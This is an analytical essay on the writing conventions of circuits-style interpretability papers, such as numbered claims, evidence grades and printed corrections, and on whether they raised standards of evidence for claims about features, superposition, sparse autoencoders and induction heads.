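# Writing conventions in circuits-style interpretability papers, and whether they raised standards of evidence

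## The papers, the conventions and the question

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. Much of the early work appeared in two places. Distill, an online machine learning journal, hosted a series called Circuits in 2020 and 2021. Since December 2021, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published its interpretability team's papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

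Articles on both sites share recognisable conventions. Authors number their claims, label how strong they think the evidence is, admit what they couldn't explain, add notes in the margin, and print corrections and other researchers' comments below the text. They also publish informal notes, which they ask readers not to treat as finished papers. Some of this is probably careful science, but a paper can be frank and well organised while resting on very little evidence, so it is fair to ask whether the conventions made the evidence any better.

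### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The number it passes on is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are right, so the people who built a network can list every number in it and still not know how it recognises a car.

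*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave an idea of what an answer would look like. It studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. One neuron in the later layers responds to cars. Its inputs include wheel and window detectors in earlier layers, and it responds most when there are wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. To use made-up numbers, if the wheel detector outputs 3, the window detector outputs 2 and both weights are 1, the car neuron outputs 5. On a photograph of a lawn, all three outputs stay near zero.

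Wheel, window and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. These three features and the weights connecting them make up a circuit. A circuit is a set of features or components, with their connecting weights, that is said to carry out an identifiable computation, so it is a hypothesis about what some of the network's arithmetic is for. Olah and colleagues pointed out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

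Language models contain circuits of another kind. Most language models are transformers, networks that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Transformers have neurons, in MLP layers, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies information from the ones with the most weight. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head computes where to copy from and what to copy separately, so researchers can study the two computations one at a time.

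Their best-known finding was the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The usual shorthand is [A][B]…[A]→[B]. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, for instance, the name "Dursley" takes up more than one token. When its first piece turns up a second time, an induction head makes the next piece more likely. Two heads in different layers do this between them:

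- A head in an earlier layer writes into each position a record of the token just before it.
- The induction head looks for positions whose record matches the current token. That lands it one place after the earlier occurrence, and it raises the probability of whatever token stands there.

A model with a single layer can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on strings of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

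### Superposition and its critics

Most of a network is less tidy than that. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this one, called polysemantic, are a large part of why the field stopped equating features with neurons. Researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons (0.8 of one and 0.6 of another, say), with a single neuron as the simplest case.

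If features are directions, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each feature is read by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. When only one feature is present, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a cut-off at zero changes to 0. This fails when two features are present, because each then reads 0.5, so it works only for features that rarely occur together. Layers with hundreds of neurons have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

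If that is how networks store things, reading single neurons is the wrong method, and researchers have usually turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert the activations at one token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers then study the entries on the list, called features, in place of the neurons. Anthropic published features extracted this way from a one-layer model in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024.

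Superposition is a hypothesis, though, and it has recently been contested. *Zoom In* used a car neuron as its example. Olah and colleagues found no clean successor to it in the next layer, where the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls this a misreading of a circuit that Cammarata and Olah had found together. No later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata never saw another circuit like it.

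Other recent work reaches similar conclusions, at least in part. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output) but none in the neurons.

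*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports evidence less favorable to Cammarata's view. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A list of neurons that keeps growing with the model is much harder to read than a short one, however clean each neuron may be.

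### Two venues and a shared circle

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread on 10 March 2020. Its first author was Chris Olah, and all six authors worked at OpenAI. A thread was a new format for Distill. It combined short articles on single circuits or small families of features with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and it had an open chat channel where readers could propose articles or ask for a small project. The editors described the content as "early stage exploratory research" and thought the format might turn out great or terrible. The Circuits thread ran to nine articles and ended in April 2021.

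Eight months later the Transformer Circuits Thread began with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Olah, by then at Anthropic, led that project and was the corresponding author of the next major paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Sam McCandlish, all thanked in *Zoom In*, co-wrote both Anthropic papers, and the first thanks Cammarata and two other contributors to the Distill thread. It also credits Distill as the inspiration for printing comments and replications under the new thread's articles. So the style moved from one site to the other along with a fairly small group of people.

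The site is still active, but its purpose has changed somewhat. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.

When the Circuits thread started, the field had no agreed way to evaluate results. Olah and colleagues noted that some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with human users, while they preferred to study a network the way a biologist studies an organism. Without a common test, a good deal depended on how authors described their results.

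### The conventions

Each of the habits is easy to show with an example.

- A listed claim is a proposition the authors set apart, usually with a number, and defend as a unit. The third of three in *Zoom In* reads: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."
- An evidence grade is an explicit label for the strength and kind of support a claim has. Olsson and colleagues gave "Medium, Correlational" to the claim that induction heads do most of the work of in-context learning in large models. (In-context learning, as they measure it, is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text.) Hedges do a similar job in the wording, by lowering the stated confidence or narrowing the scope: induction heads "might" be responsible.
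- Sections on open questions collect what the authors can't account for. Under the heading "Unexplained Curiosities", Olsson and colleagues reported that their in-context learning score came out roughly the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.
- A negative result is a finding that a method or hypothesis failed a test it could have passed. Elhage and colleagues thought that pairs of attention heads acting as a single unit were very elegant in theory, then measured their effect in a two-layer model and found it small.
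- A margin note is a short remark placed beside the text or opened from it. Next to their formal definition of an induction head, Olsson and colleagues put a note admitting that real heads don't fit it perfectly.
- Printed comments and corrections stay attached to the article. In the paper by Elhage and colleagues, a notice above one diagram warns that a bug in the team's own code had spoiled it, and the corrected version appears further down the page.
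- An informal research note is a short published report that its authors say should not be read as a finished paper. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The October issue, in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for reading a model's intermediate layers, repeats the request word for word.

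### Readable, checkable, well supported

People who like this style tend to call it rigorous, but they use the word for at least three different merits. To distinguish them, suppose a team suspects that one attention head in a small language model helps it close brackets. They have looked at twenty hand-picked passages of code, and in fourteen of them the head put most of its attention on the unclosed bracket. They have never switched the head off to see what happens.

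Researchers could write, "Head 3.7 exhibits attention behaviour suggestive of delimiter-sensitive functionality in structured contexts." Or they could write, "We claim that head 3.7 helps the model close brackets. Our evidence is weak and correlational. The head did what we expected in 14 of 20 passages that we chose ourselves. We haven't switched it off. If the model closes brackets just as well without it, we are wrong." They could also publish nothing yet, switch the head off on a thousand fresh passages, and make the claim only if the model then leaves more brackets unclosed.

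The first two versions rest on the same evidence, but the second is more readable and more checkable. Readability is how quickly and accurately a reader grasps what a paper says, and checkability is how easily a reader can find what would refute a claim, and test it. These often improve together, but one can improve without the other. "Head 3.7 closes brackets" is plainer than either version but gives a sceptic no help in checking it. A patient reader might find a turgid paper quite easy to check if all its passages and code were attached.

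Only the third course changes the evidential standard, which is the amount and kind of evidence required to make or accept a claim. The team could still write up the thousand-passage experiment in the prose of the first version.

"Made or accepted" covers two standards, one for publishing a claim and one for believing it, and the conventions may push them in opposite directions. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they wanted to "establish a norm" of reporting indirect evidence even when it isn't conclusive, which openly lowers the standard for publishing. Labels on the evidence are supposed to compensate by showing readers how much more support a claim needs before they should believe it. Whether they do depends on how readers use them, and in particular on whether "medium, correlational" is still attached when someone else cites the result two years later.

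Did numbering claims, grading evidence and printing corrections lead researchers to demand more before they made or accepted a claim, help outsiders catch wrong claims, or chiefly make papers easier to read? Each effect would leave different traces. If standards rose, authors should have held back or toned down claims for want of a particular test, and readers should have refused to build on a result until someone had run it. If claims became easier to check, outsiders should have found the decisive experiment in the paper itself and run it. If papers mainly became easier to read, many people should be able to say accurately what a paper claimed, but such claims should hold up about as often as before.

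## Numbered claims and numbered arguments

A numbered sentence counts as a listed claim only if it could be false and has its own evidence. Research papers contain several other things that look like listed claims.

Machine-learning papers often number their contributions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) ends its introduction with two numbered items, both of them new methods. A method, unlike a finding, cannot be refuted by examining a network. The paper states its main finding in the title, not in the numbered list.

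Researchers write down a registered hypothesis before the experiment, usually somewhere public, so that they can't fit it to the results afterwards. The claims listed in *Zoom In*, however, came out of the thousands of hours Olah and colleagues had already spent looking at neurons, so those observations can't also count as an independent test of the claims.

*Zoom In* also has a slogan, a phrase that people remember and nobody defends. It repeats "Science zoomed in" three times in one early paragraph, which is a good line but contains no testable claim.

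### Three claims and a model from biology

The features claim in *Zoom In* is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", correspond to directions, and "can be rigorously studied and understood". The circuits claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be rigorously studied and understood. The universality claim is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

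Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and noted that others had already suggested versions of the features and universality claims. They meant each claim both empirically, as a description of what neural networks are like, and normatively, as a useful way to understand them.

Olah and colleagues took the format of numbered claims from biology. Many textbooks list three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form out of free material, much as crystals do. The third claim was badly wrong, because new cells come from the division of old ones. Olah and colleagues chose the example partly for that reason. They saw a lot of value in stating a strong version of something one believes, even if it may turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's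 third claim did.

Schwann's three claims about cells are a slightly weaker precedent than they appear. Olah and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the translation, so the neat list may owe as much to textbook writers as to Schwann. The claim that cells form like crystals failed because it described a particular process, and people with microscopes could watch cells and see a different one. The claim that the cell is the basic unit has lasted mostly because it is right, but "unit" is also somewhat vague. If a strong false claim is useful because people can find out that it's false, then the claims in *Zoom In* need to be as specific as the one about crystals.

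### Seven arguments about curves

The most careful evidence in the essay concerns one family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues believed that these neurons detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They picked curves because the case is moderately controversial. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, and many doubt that single neurons detect ears or faces. The essay gives seven numbered arguments:

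1. **Feature visualisation.** A program adjusts an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and curves appear. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so curves can't be a mere accompaniment of the real cause. The neuron might still respond to other things that the program didn't arrive at.
2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain poorer ones. A common second cause would have shown up here. A cause that is rare in the photographs wouldn't.
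3. **Synthetic examples.** The team drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neuron fired only near its own orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners didn't excite it much. That disposes of the closest rivals, a line detector and a corner detector, but the test covers only what somebody thought to draw.
4. **Joint tuning.** When the team rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started, all the way round the circle. If each neuron were really detecting some curved object of its own, such as a cup handle, there would be no such handover. Anything that always turns with the curve would pass the test as well.
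5. **Feature implementation.** The neuron's weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors are positive along the line of a curve, so it adds up short pieces that point the right way. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation count against it. The team saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, though there were many small weights whose role they didn't understand.
6. **Feature use.** Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, so the rest of the network uses the signal as information about curves. A second stimulus could escape notice if it did later layers little harm.
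7. **Handwritten circuits.** The team set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the neurons work, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. An account with an essential step missing would probably have failed. The imitation wasn't exact, though, and two different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour.

The seven arguments are strong together because they can go wrong in different ways. Drawings can separate things that occur together in photographs. Evidence from the weights doesn't depend, as drawings do, on what someone thinks to draw. All seven could still miss a rare stimulus that excites the neurons weakly, perhaps through the many small weights, as Olah and colleagues conceded. They concluded that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other cause is rare or weak. They also thought the case met the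 standards of neuroscience as they understood them.

Some of this rigour came from outside the team. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on their failure to use tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as orientation, and on the importance of families of neurons. The arguments from synthetic examples and joint tuning look like responses to his criticism. He seems to have raised the standard of evidence before publication, and the numbered list then let readers see that the work had been done.

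The list was also meant as a toolkit, since none of the arguments is specific to curves. All seven also worked, with some tweaking, for neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns. Some became too laborious for a dog-head detector in a later layer, and Olah and colleagues wrote that visualisation and dataset examples alone were already quite strong evidence.

That is too generous for a claim about directions. A footnote in Olah's informal essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) describes a layer that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but no dog-head detector yet. A researcher who searches that layer for the direction that best predicts dog heads will find one, because snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog head well. Images that activate that direction will show dog heads. The feature-use argument is more likely to expose the mistake, because later neurons may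 use the snout and fur detectors separately. The risk is smaller with a single neuron, since no researcher chose its weights to match a label.

The curve detectors illustrate the claim that neurons or directions are typically understandable, but the seven arguments support a claim about only one family of neurons in one network. For the broader claim, Olah and colleagues relied mostly on their own long experience of looking at neurons.

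### What would refute the claims

Universality, the claim that similar features form in different models, is the most like Schwann's claim that cells form like crystals, because experiments could show it to be wrong. Researchers could train a dozen vision models of different designs and look for curve detectors. If most of the models had none, and the same were true of other well-studied features, the claim would be wrong.

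Olah and colleagues had made an informal start on this. They found curve detectors and the coarse-to-fine detectors in several image models, including four well-known ones and some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and described what a proper test would need. Researchers would have to characterise several features, show that those features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation isn't enough to show that two features are the same, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same images.

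The universality claim doesn't specify how many features must recur. "Analogous features and circuits form" is true even if two features recur and thousands don't, and Olah and colleagues admitted they couldn't tell whether the two they had found were typical. They also wrote that circuits research could survive if universality, the easiest of the three claims to refute, proved false, but they didn't think it could survive if either of the other two did.

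The features claim is harder to test because it combines three statements. If two quite different lists of features described the same layer equally well, that ought to refute the statement that features are *the* fundamental unit. But *Zoom In* does not define "fundamental", so a defender can reply that one of the lists must be wrong.

The claim that features correspond to directions would be false if a network used some property of its input that no single direction represents. But the essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one that yields a single number, and adds that in this essay the features of networks are directions. Under that definition, a property that needs two directions isn't a feature, so it can't be a counterexample to the claim.

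The phrase "can be rigorously studied and understood" is the hardest part of the claim to disprove. If ten researchers spend a year on a neuron and give up, someone else might still understand it. Polysemantic neurons don't count against the claim either, even though Olah and colleagues called them a major challenge, because the clean feature may lie along some other direction.

A falsifiable version of the claim is easy to write. One team picks 100 neurons at random from InceptionV1 and describes each in a sentence. For each neuron, a second team sees only the sentence and two new images, and predicts which image excites the neuron more. If the second team does no better than chance on most of the neurons, the claim is false.

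The circuits claim also contains the word "can", and the rest of it is nearly true by definition. The glossary defines a circuit as any subgraph of the network, so the weights between features in adjacent layers already form one. The substantive claims are in the accounts of particular circuits. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues described separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, each of which inhibits the other. If that's correct, removing the inhibiting weights should make the left-facing detectors respond more to dogs that face right. Olah and colleagues promised such a test in a later article.

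A failed test of that kind would refute one account of one circuit, but not the circuits claim. Cammarata's recent rejection of the car circuit, one of the essay's three worked examples, didn't refute the claim either. Olah and colleagues wrote that circuits are "very much falsifiable", which is true of individual circuits but doesn't show that the numbered claim is falsifiable.

### Two senses, and room to retreat

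The claims have both an empirical and a normative sense, so a critic can refute one sense and be answered with the other. If a critic shows that a layer has no unique set of features, a defender may reply that features are still the most useful way to look at it. A defender may also reply that networks still consist of features when a critic shows that another unit is more useful for a given purpose. This can happen without bad faith when different defenders hold the claim in different senses.

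Olah and colleagues anticipated this objection by using the Schwann example to argue that a strong claim can be useful even when it is false. That is a reasonable defence of universality, and of "they correspond to directions" if one ignores the glossary. It doesn't defend "can be understood", which is too weak to be proved false as Schwann's claim about crystals was.

A better defence is to say what the claim is supposed to be useful for, because then the normative sense becomes testable too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did roughly this in the paper that introduced Anthropic's sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They listed three conditions for a useful set of features:

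- Researchers can describe when each feature is active.
- They can describe its effects on later computation, and the two descriptions agree.
- Together the features account for a significant part of what the layer does.

They then asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took "an agnostic position", though they thought their results on universality leaned towards the first answer. Three years earlier Olah, who also co-wrote this paper, had listed features as the fundamental unit. The newer paper keeps the normative sense and leaves the empirical one open. It retreats from the earlier claim openly, so readers can tell which of the two senses the experiments are about.

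### The features claim since 2020

Leask and colleagues supplied the definition that *Zoom In* lacked. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). That is close to what "fundamental unit" would have to mean for the features claim to be refutable. They then tested whether SAEs find such a set.

They trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. To compare two SAEs, they measured how closely each feature's direction in the larger one matched the nearest direction in the smaller one. If the similarity was 0.7 or less, on a scale where 1 means identical, they called the feature novel. For instance, one feature in the SAE with 1,536 features responded to the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Adding all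 the novel features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so they carried information that it had missed.

Estimates of how many features were missing differ. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, give about one-third. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier forum report of the same work by Bussmann and Leask (2024), opens with 35%. Yet both versions of the study count 657 novel features out of 1,536 for the two smallest SAEs, which is 43%. The estimate also depends on the cut-off. Bussmann and Leask called their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and the later version of the study used 0.4 for a pair of SAEs on a Gemma model. It is safe to conclude that smaller SAEs miss a substantial share of what larger ones find, but that share isn't fixed at a third.

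In a different experiment, Leask and colleagues tested whether the features are atomic or mixtures by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a large first one. The feature for Einstein split into pieces such as science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked that feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

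They traced this to the way SAEs learn. A network might represent three colours and three shapes. An SAE could cover these with six features, but a blue square would then activate two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it would activate only one. Training penalises the number and strength of active features, which pushes a large SAE towards learning a "blue square" feature even if the network represents blue and square separately.

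These results are strong evidence against the idea that SAEs find canonical units, but they have limits. The pieces accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the decomposition was far from complete. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a close match, so the features are fairly stable unless the size changes. They studied two language models and said they were unsure whether canonical units exist. On the features claim, they showed that the favoured tool doesn't find fundamental units, but a network may still have some.

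They didn't present their work as a test of that claim. They cited *Zoom In* for the general aim of reverse-engineering networks, for the early hope that single neurons would be the right units, and for polysemantic neurons. They targeted a conjecture they attributed to Bricken and colleagues, that a large enough SAE might find the "true features". Lin and Liu wrote that the finding overturned assumptions the SAE papers had never stated. That is a little harsh on Bricken and colleagues, who had raised the question but declined to answer it. Neither paper discussed the 2020 sentence that stated the assumption most boldly.

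The part about directions had a separate problem. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, which requires two directions. On a single line from Monday to Sunday, those two neighbouring days would be the farthest apart.

Olah answered in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The discussion was again about a later paper than *Zoom In*: *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks. Olah now thought that its definition of a linear representation conflated two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that their vectors add up and a stronger instance of a feature is the same vector made longer. The circle of days can satisfy the linear claim, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the centre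 giving its strength.

Olah wrote that most work in the field can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but that if representations aren't linear, "it's back to the drawing board". This gave the features claim the refutation condition it had never had. But Olah supplied the condition only after the one-dimensional version of the claim had run into trouble, and it allowed researchers to drop that version while keeping linearity.

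The meaning of "feature" has also changed. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can interpret, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues preferred the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular. That definition is hard to refute, because when a feature doesn't get its own neuron, the network may just have been too small.

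By 2026 researchers had largely divided the question into smaller ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, sorts methods by how strong a claim about a feature their results can support. That seems more productive than asking whether features are fundamental. The current dispute over whether to study neurons or other directions can't settle that old claim, because a neuron is itself a direction and the claim could be true whichever side is right.

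### The universality claim since 2020

Universality has been easier to defend, partly because its advocates now make a weaker claim. By 2023 Olah thought it would probably be true "to at least some extent", which very little evidence could count against.

The evidence has improved, however. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used an affine map to transfer features between language models of different sizes. An affine map multiplies every activation vector by one fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so it can rotate, stretch and shift the whole activation space but can't rearrange features one by one. The weights of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transferred effectively, which is a good sign that the two models arrange many of the same features in much the same way. Chen and colleagues concluded that small and large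 models learn highly similar representation spaces.

This goes well beyond pictures of curve detectors in a few image models, but it covers only half of the listed claim, which was about features *and circuits*. Two models could represent the same features and compute them with different weights, and the proper test in *Zoom In* required researchers to compare the weights as well. Chen and colleagues' work supports the universality claim, but its main purpose was practical, since training an SAE on a small model and moving it to a large one saves computing power.

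### The lists that open three later papers

Later papers from the same circle still listed their results near the top, and the results became narrower. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists five, introduced by "In our toy models, we are able to demonstrate that". Elhage, Hume and colleagues stated their contribution to the field separately, and added after the list that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

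A reader can test these items by rerunning the experiment, and the team published code for some of it. They gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The first item on the list, "Superposition is a real, observed phenomenon", is true of that network. But people may quote the item without its introduction, and it then sounds like a claim about every network, which researchers still dispute.

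Bricken and colleagues separated their results by how general they were. They studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, and most of their analysis concerned a single SAE with 4,096 features. For a few features, they argued in detail that each had a specific function and didn't correspond to any neuron, and they called this an existence proof. They argued separately that the typical feature is interpretable and that the features explain a fair amount of what the layer does. *Zoom In* had not separated these two levels of claim. With the claims separated, a critic who finds a hundred meaningless features would weaken the claim about the typical feature but not the existence proof. Bricken and colleagues also made it easy to look for such features by putting every feature from 90 trained SAEs online.

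Elhage and colleagues had divided their claims differently in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They put what they had found by reverse-engineering small models under one heading and their conceptual lessons, for which they claimed no novelty, under another. One finding, that a one-layer model with only attention heads "can be understood as" a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams, is specific enough to check by hand.

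A bigram predicts the next token from the current one, such as "Obama", which often follows "Barack". A skip-trigram also uses one earlier token. For example, it might add 2 to the score for "arrow" if "bow" appeared earlier and the current token is "and". Elhage and colleagues showed how to turn a model's weights into tables of such adjustments.

This is false as an exact statement about the mathematics. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the earlier tokens. If "bow" gets all of it, "arrow" gains 2. If "bow" shares it equally with another word, "arrow" gains only 1. A table with a single entry for "bow … and → arrow" cannot give both values. Elhage and colleagues noted beside the text that the division of attention depends on every earlier token, but they did not add this qualification to the main claim.

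As an approximation, the claim has held up unevenly across its two halves, bigrams and skip-trigrams. In 2024 some of Anthropic's own researchers tried to reproduce the skip-trigram tables and found the results unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. In the best runs, roughly 25 to 75% of the entries were skip-trigrams that made sense. They advised suspicion of any table where less than about 10% did, because a reader might be seeing patterns that aren't there. The bigram half has held up better, and in larger models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that trained language models contain small sets of parameters that make bigram predictions, and that removing them drastically harms the model. Elhage and colleagues put both halves into one sentence, so anyone who cites it now has to say which half they mean.

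## Stating how strong the evidence is

Anyone who cites the skip-trigram claim can easily miss its qualification, which stands beside the text and not in the claim. In their next major paper, many of the same researchers graded each claim in a table, where a reader can hardly overlook the doubts. That is one of four ways to qualify a claim, and people often call all four hedging:

- A hedge on confidence lowers how sure the authors say they are. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic's researchers interpret one result "tentatively, as a trace of metacognition".
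- A hedge on scope makes the claim smaller. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small language models, concludes that induction circuits help to cause in-context learning, but not that attention matters more than the MLP layers.
- An evidence grade labels the support for one claim. Olsson and colleagues gave "Strong, Causal" to the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models.
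- An epistemic status line covers a whole document. On LessWrong, a forum that carries a lot of interpretability research, authors often open a post with the words "Epistemic status:" and a remark on how sure they are or how much work they did. The disclaimer that opens the informal notes from Anthropic does the same job.

Authors can hedge the scope of a claim and still be completely confident in the narrower claim. Readers can't tell from a status line which of ten claims is poorly supported. An evidence grade could be the most informative of the four, because it gives both the strength and the kind of support for a single claim.

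### The induction-head hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying seems too narrow to explain that, so the hypothesis also covers a looser version, written [A*][B*]…[A]→[B]. The head finds something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. For instance, if a text gives a sentence in English and then in French, the head could find the next English word to be translated and make its French equivalent more likely.

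"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identified induction heads by testing whether they literally copied repeated random tokens. Because this test is narrow, the paper also had to show that the heads it selected perform the broader functions attributed to induction heads.

Their measure of in-context learning compares a model's loss at two positions in a text. Loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. If a model gives the right token a probability of 10% at position 50 and 15% at position 500, its loss falls from 2.3 to 1.9, and its score is the difference, 0.4. The team averaged this difference over many texts.

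Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where they give a model a few worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and see whether it answers "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that few-shot learning had received more attention, but they preferred the loss measure because it is more general and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They admitted that the loss measure doesn't isolate particular behaviours, but wrote that on average it correlates with few-shot learning.

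"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper also reports more than 50,000 ablations. In each one, the researchers removed one attention head from a trained or partly trained model and measured what changed.

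### Six arguments and a table

Three of the six arguments are experimental. The first is that induction heads form early in training, in the same narrow window when the in-context learning score jumps from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, don't show this jump.

For the second argument, the team tried to move the jump by altering the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key (the vector that later positions match against) with the previous token's key. This lets a single layer do the work that normally takes two. One-layer models then made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

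The third argument is direct ablation, in which induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues said the same evidence only suggested that these heads account for a majority of it, because a head can also affect predictions through the MLP layers, and removing it may disturb those layers in ways that have little to do with the head's usual role.

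The other three arguments are more indirect. For the fourth, Olsson and colleagues found heads in large models that pass the literal copying test and also perform more sophisticated tasks. One helps to translate between English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0", where the digit depends on the kinds of word in the line, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. The fifth is based on the mechanism, since a head that searches the text for earlier examples should do better when the text contains more of them. The sixth is that small and large models look alike on every measurement, so the mechanism is probably the same.

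Each argument has its own table of grades, and a summary table keeps the strongest grade for each claim:

| Induction heads contribute | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic |
| The majority of it | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

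The cell at the bottom right covers the hypothesis itself. Its grade of "Medium, Correlational" comes entirely from the timing, because the other evidence is weaker or missing. The team had no ablations for the full-scale models. They estimated that the computation for a full set grows as roughly the 1.33 power of a model's size, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 10,000 times as much as one with 13 million. The argument from the mechanism is also blank here, since it can't show what fraction of the work induction heads do. The team graded the translation and pattern-matching heads only "Plausibility", and the likeness between small and large models "Analogy". They graded the altered architecture "Weak, Interventional", as they had tried it only with one and two layers.

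The timing argument has an obvious confound, which Olsson and colleagues pointed out themselves. An induction head needs two layers to work together. Perhaps the model first learns to use its layers together in that window, and many other two-layer mechanisms form alongside induction heads. The timing would then look the same even if induction heads accounted for only a tenth of in-context learning. If so, the timing is decent evidence that induction heads are connected with in-context learning, but hardly evidence that they account for most of it. Yet the timing argument has the same grade in both rows.

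It also has the same grade in all three columns. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only about 15 of each large one, and they wrote that a coincidence among 15 points is weaker evidence. By that reasoning, the large-model cell should probably have read "Weak, Correlational".

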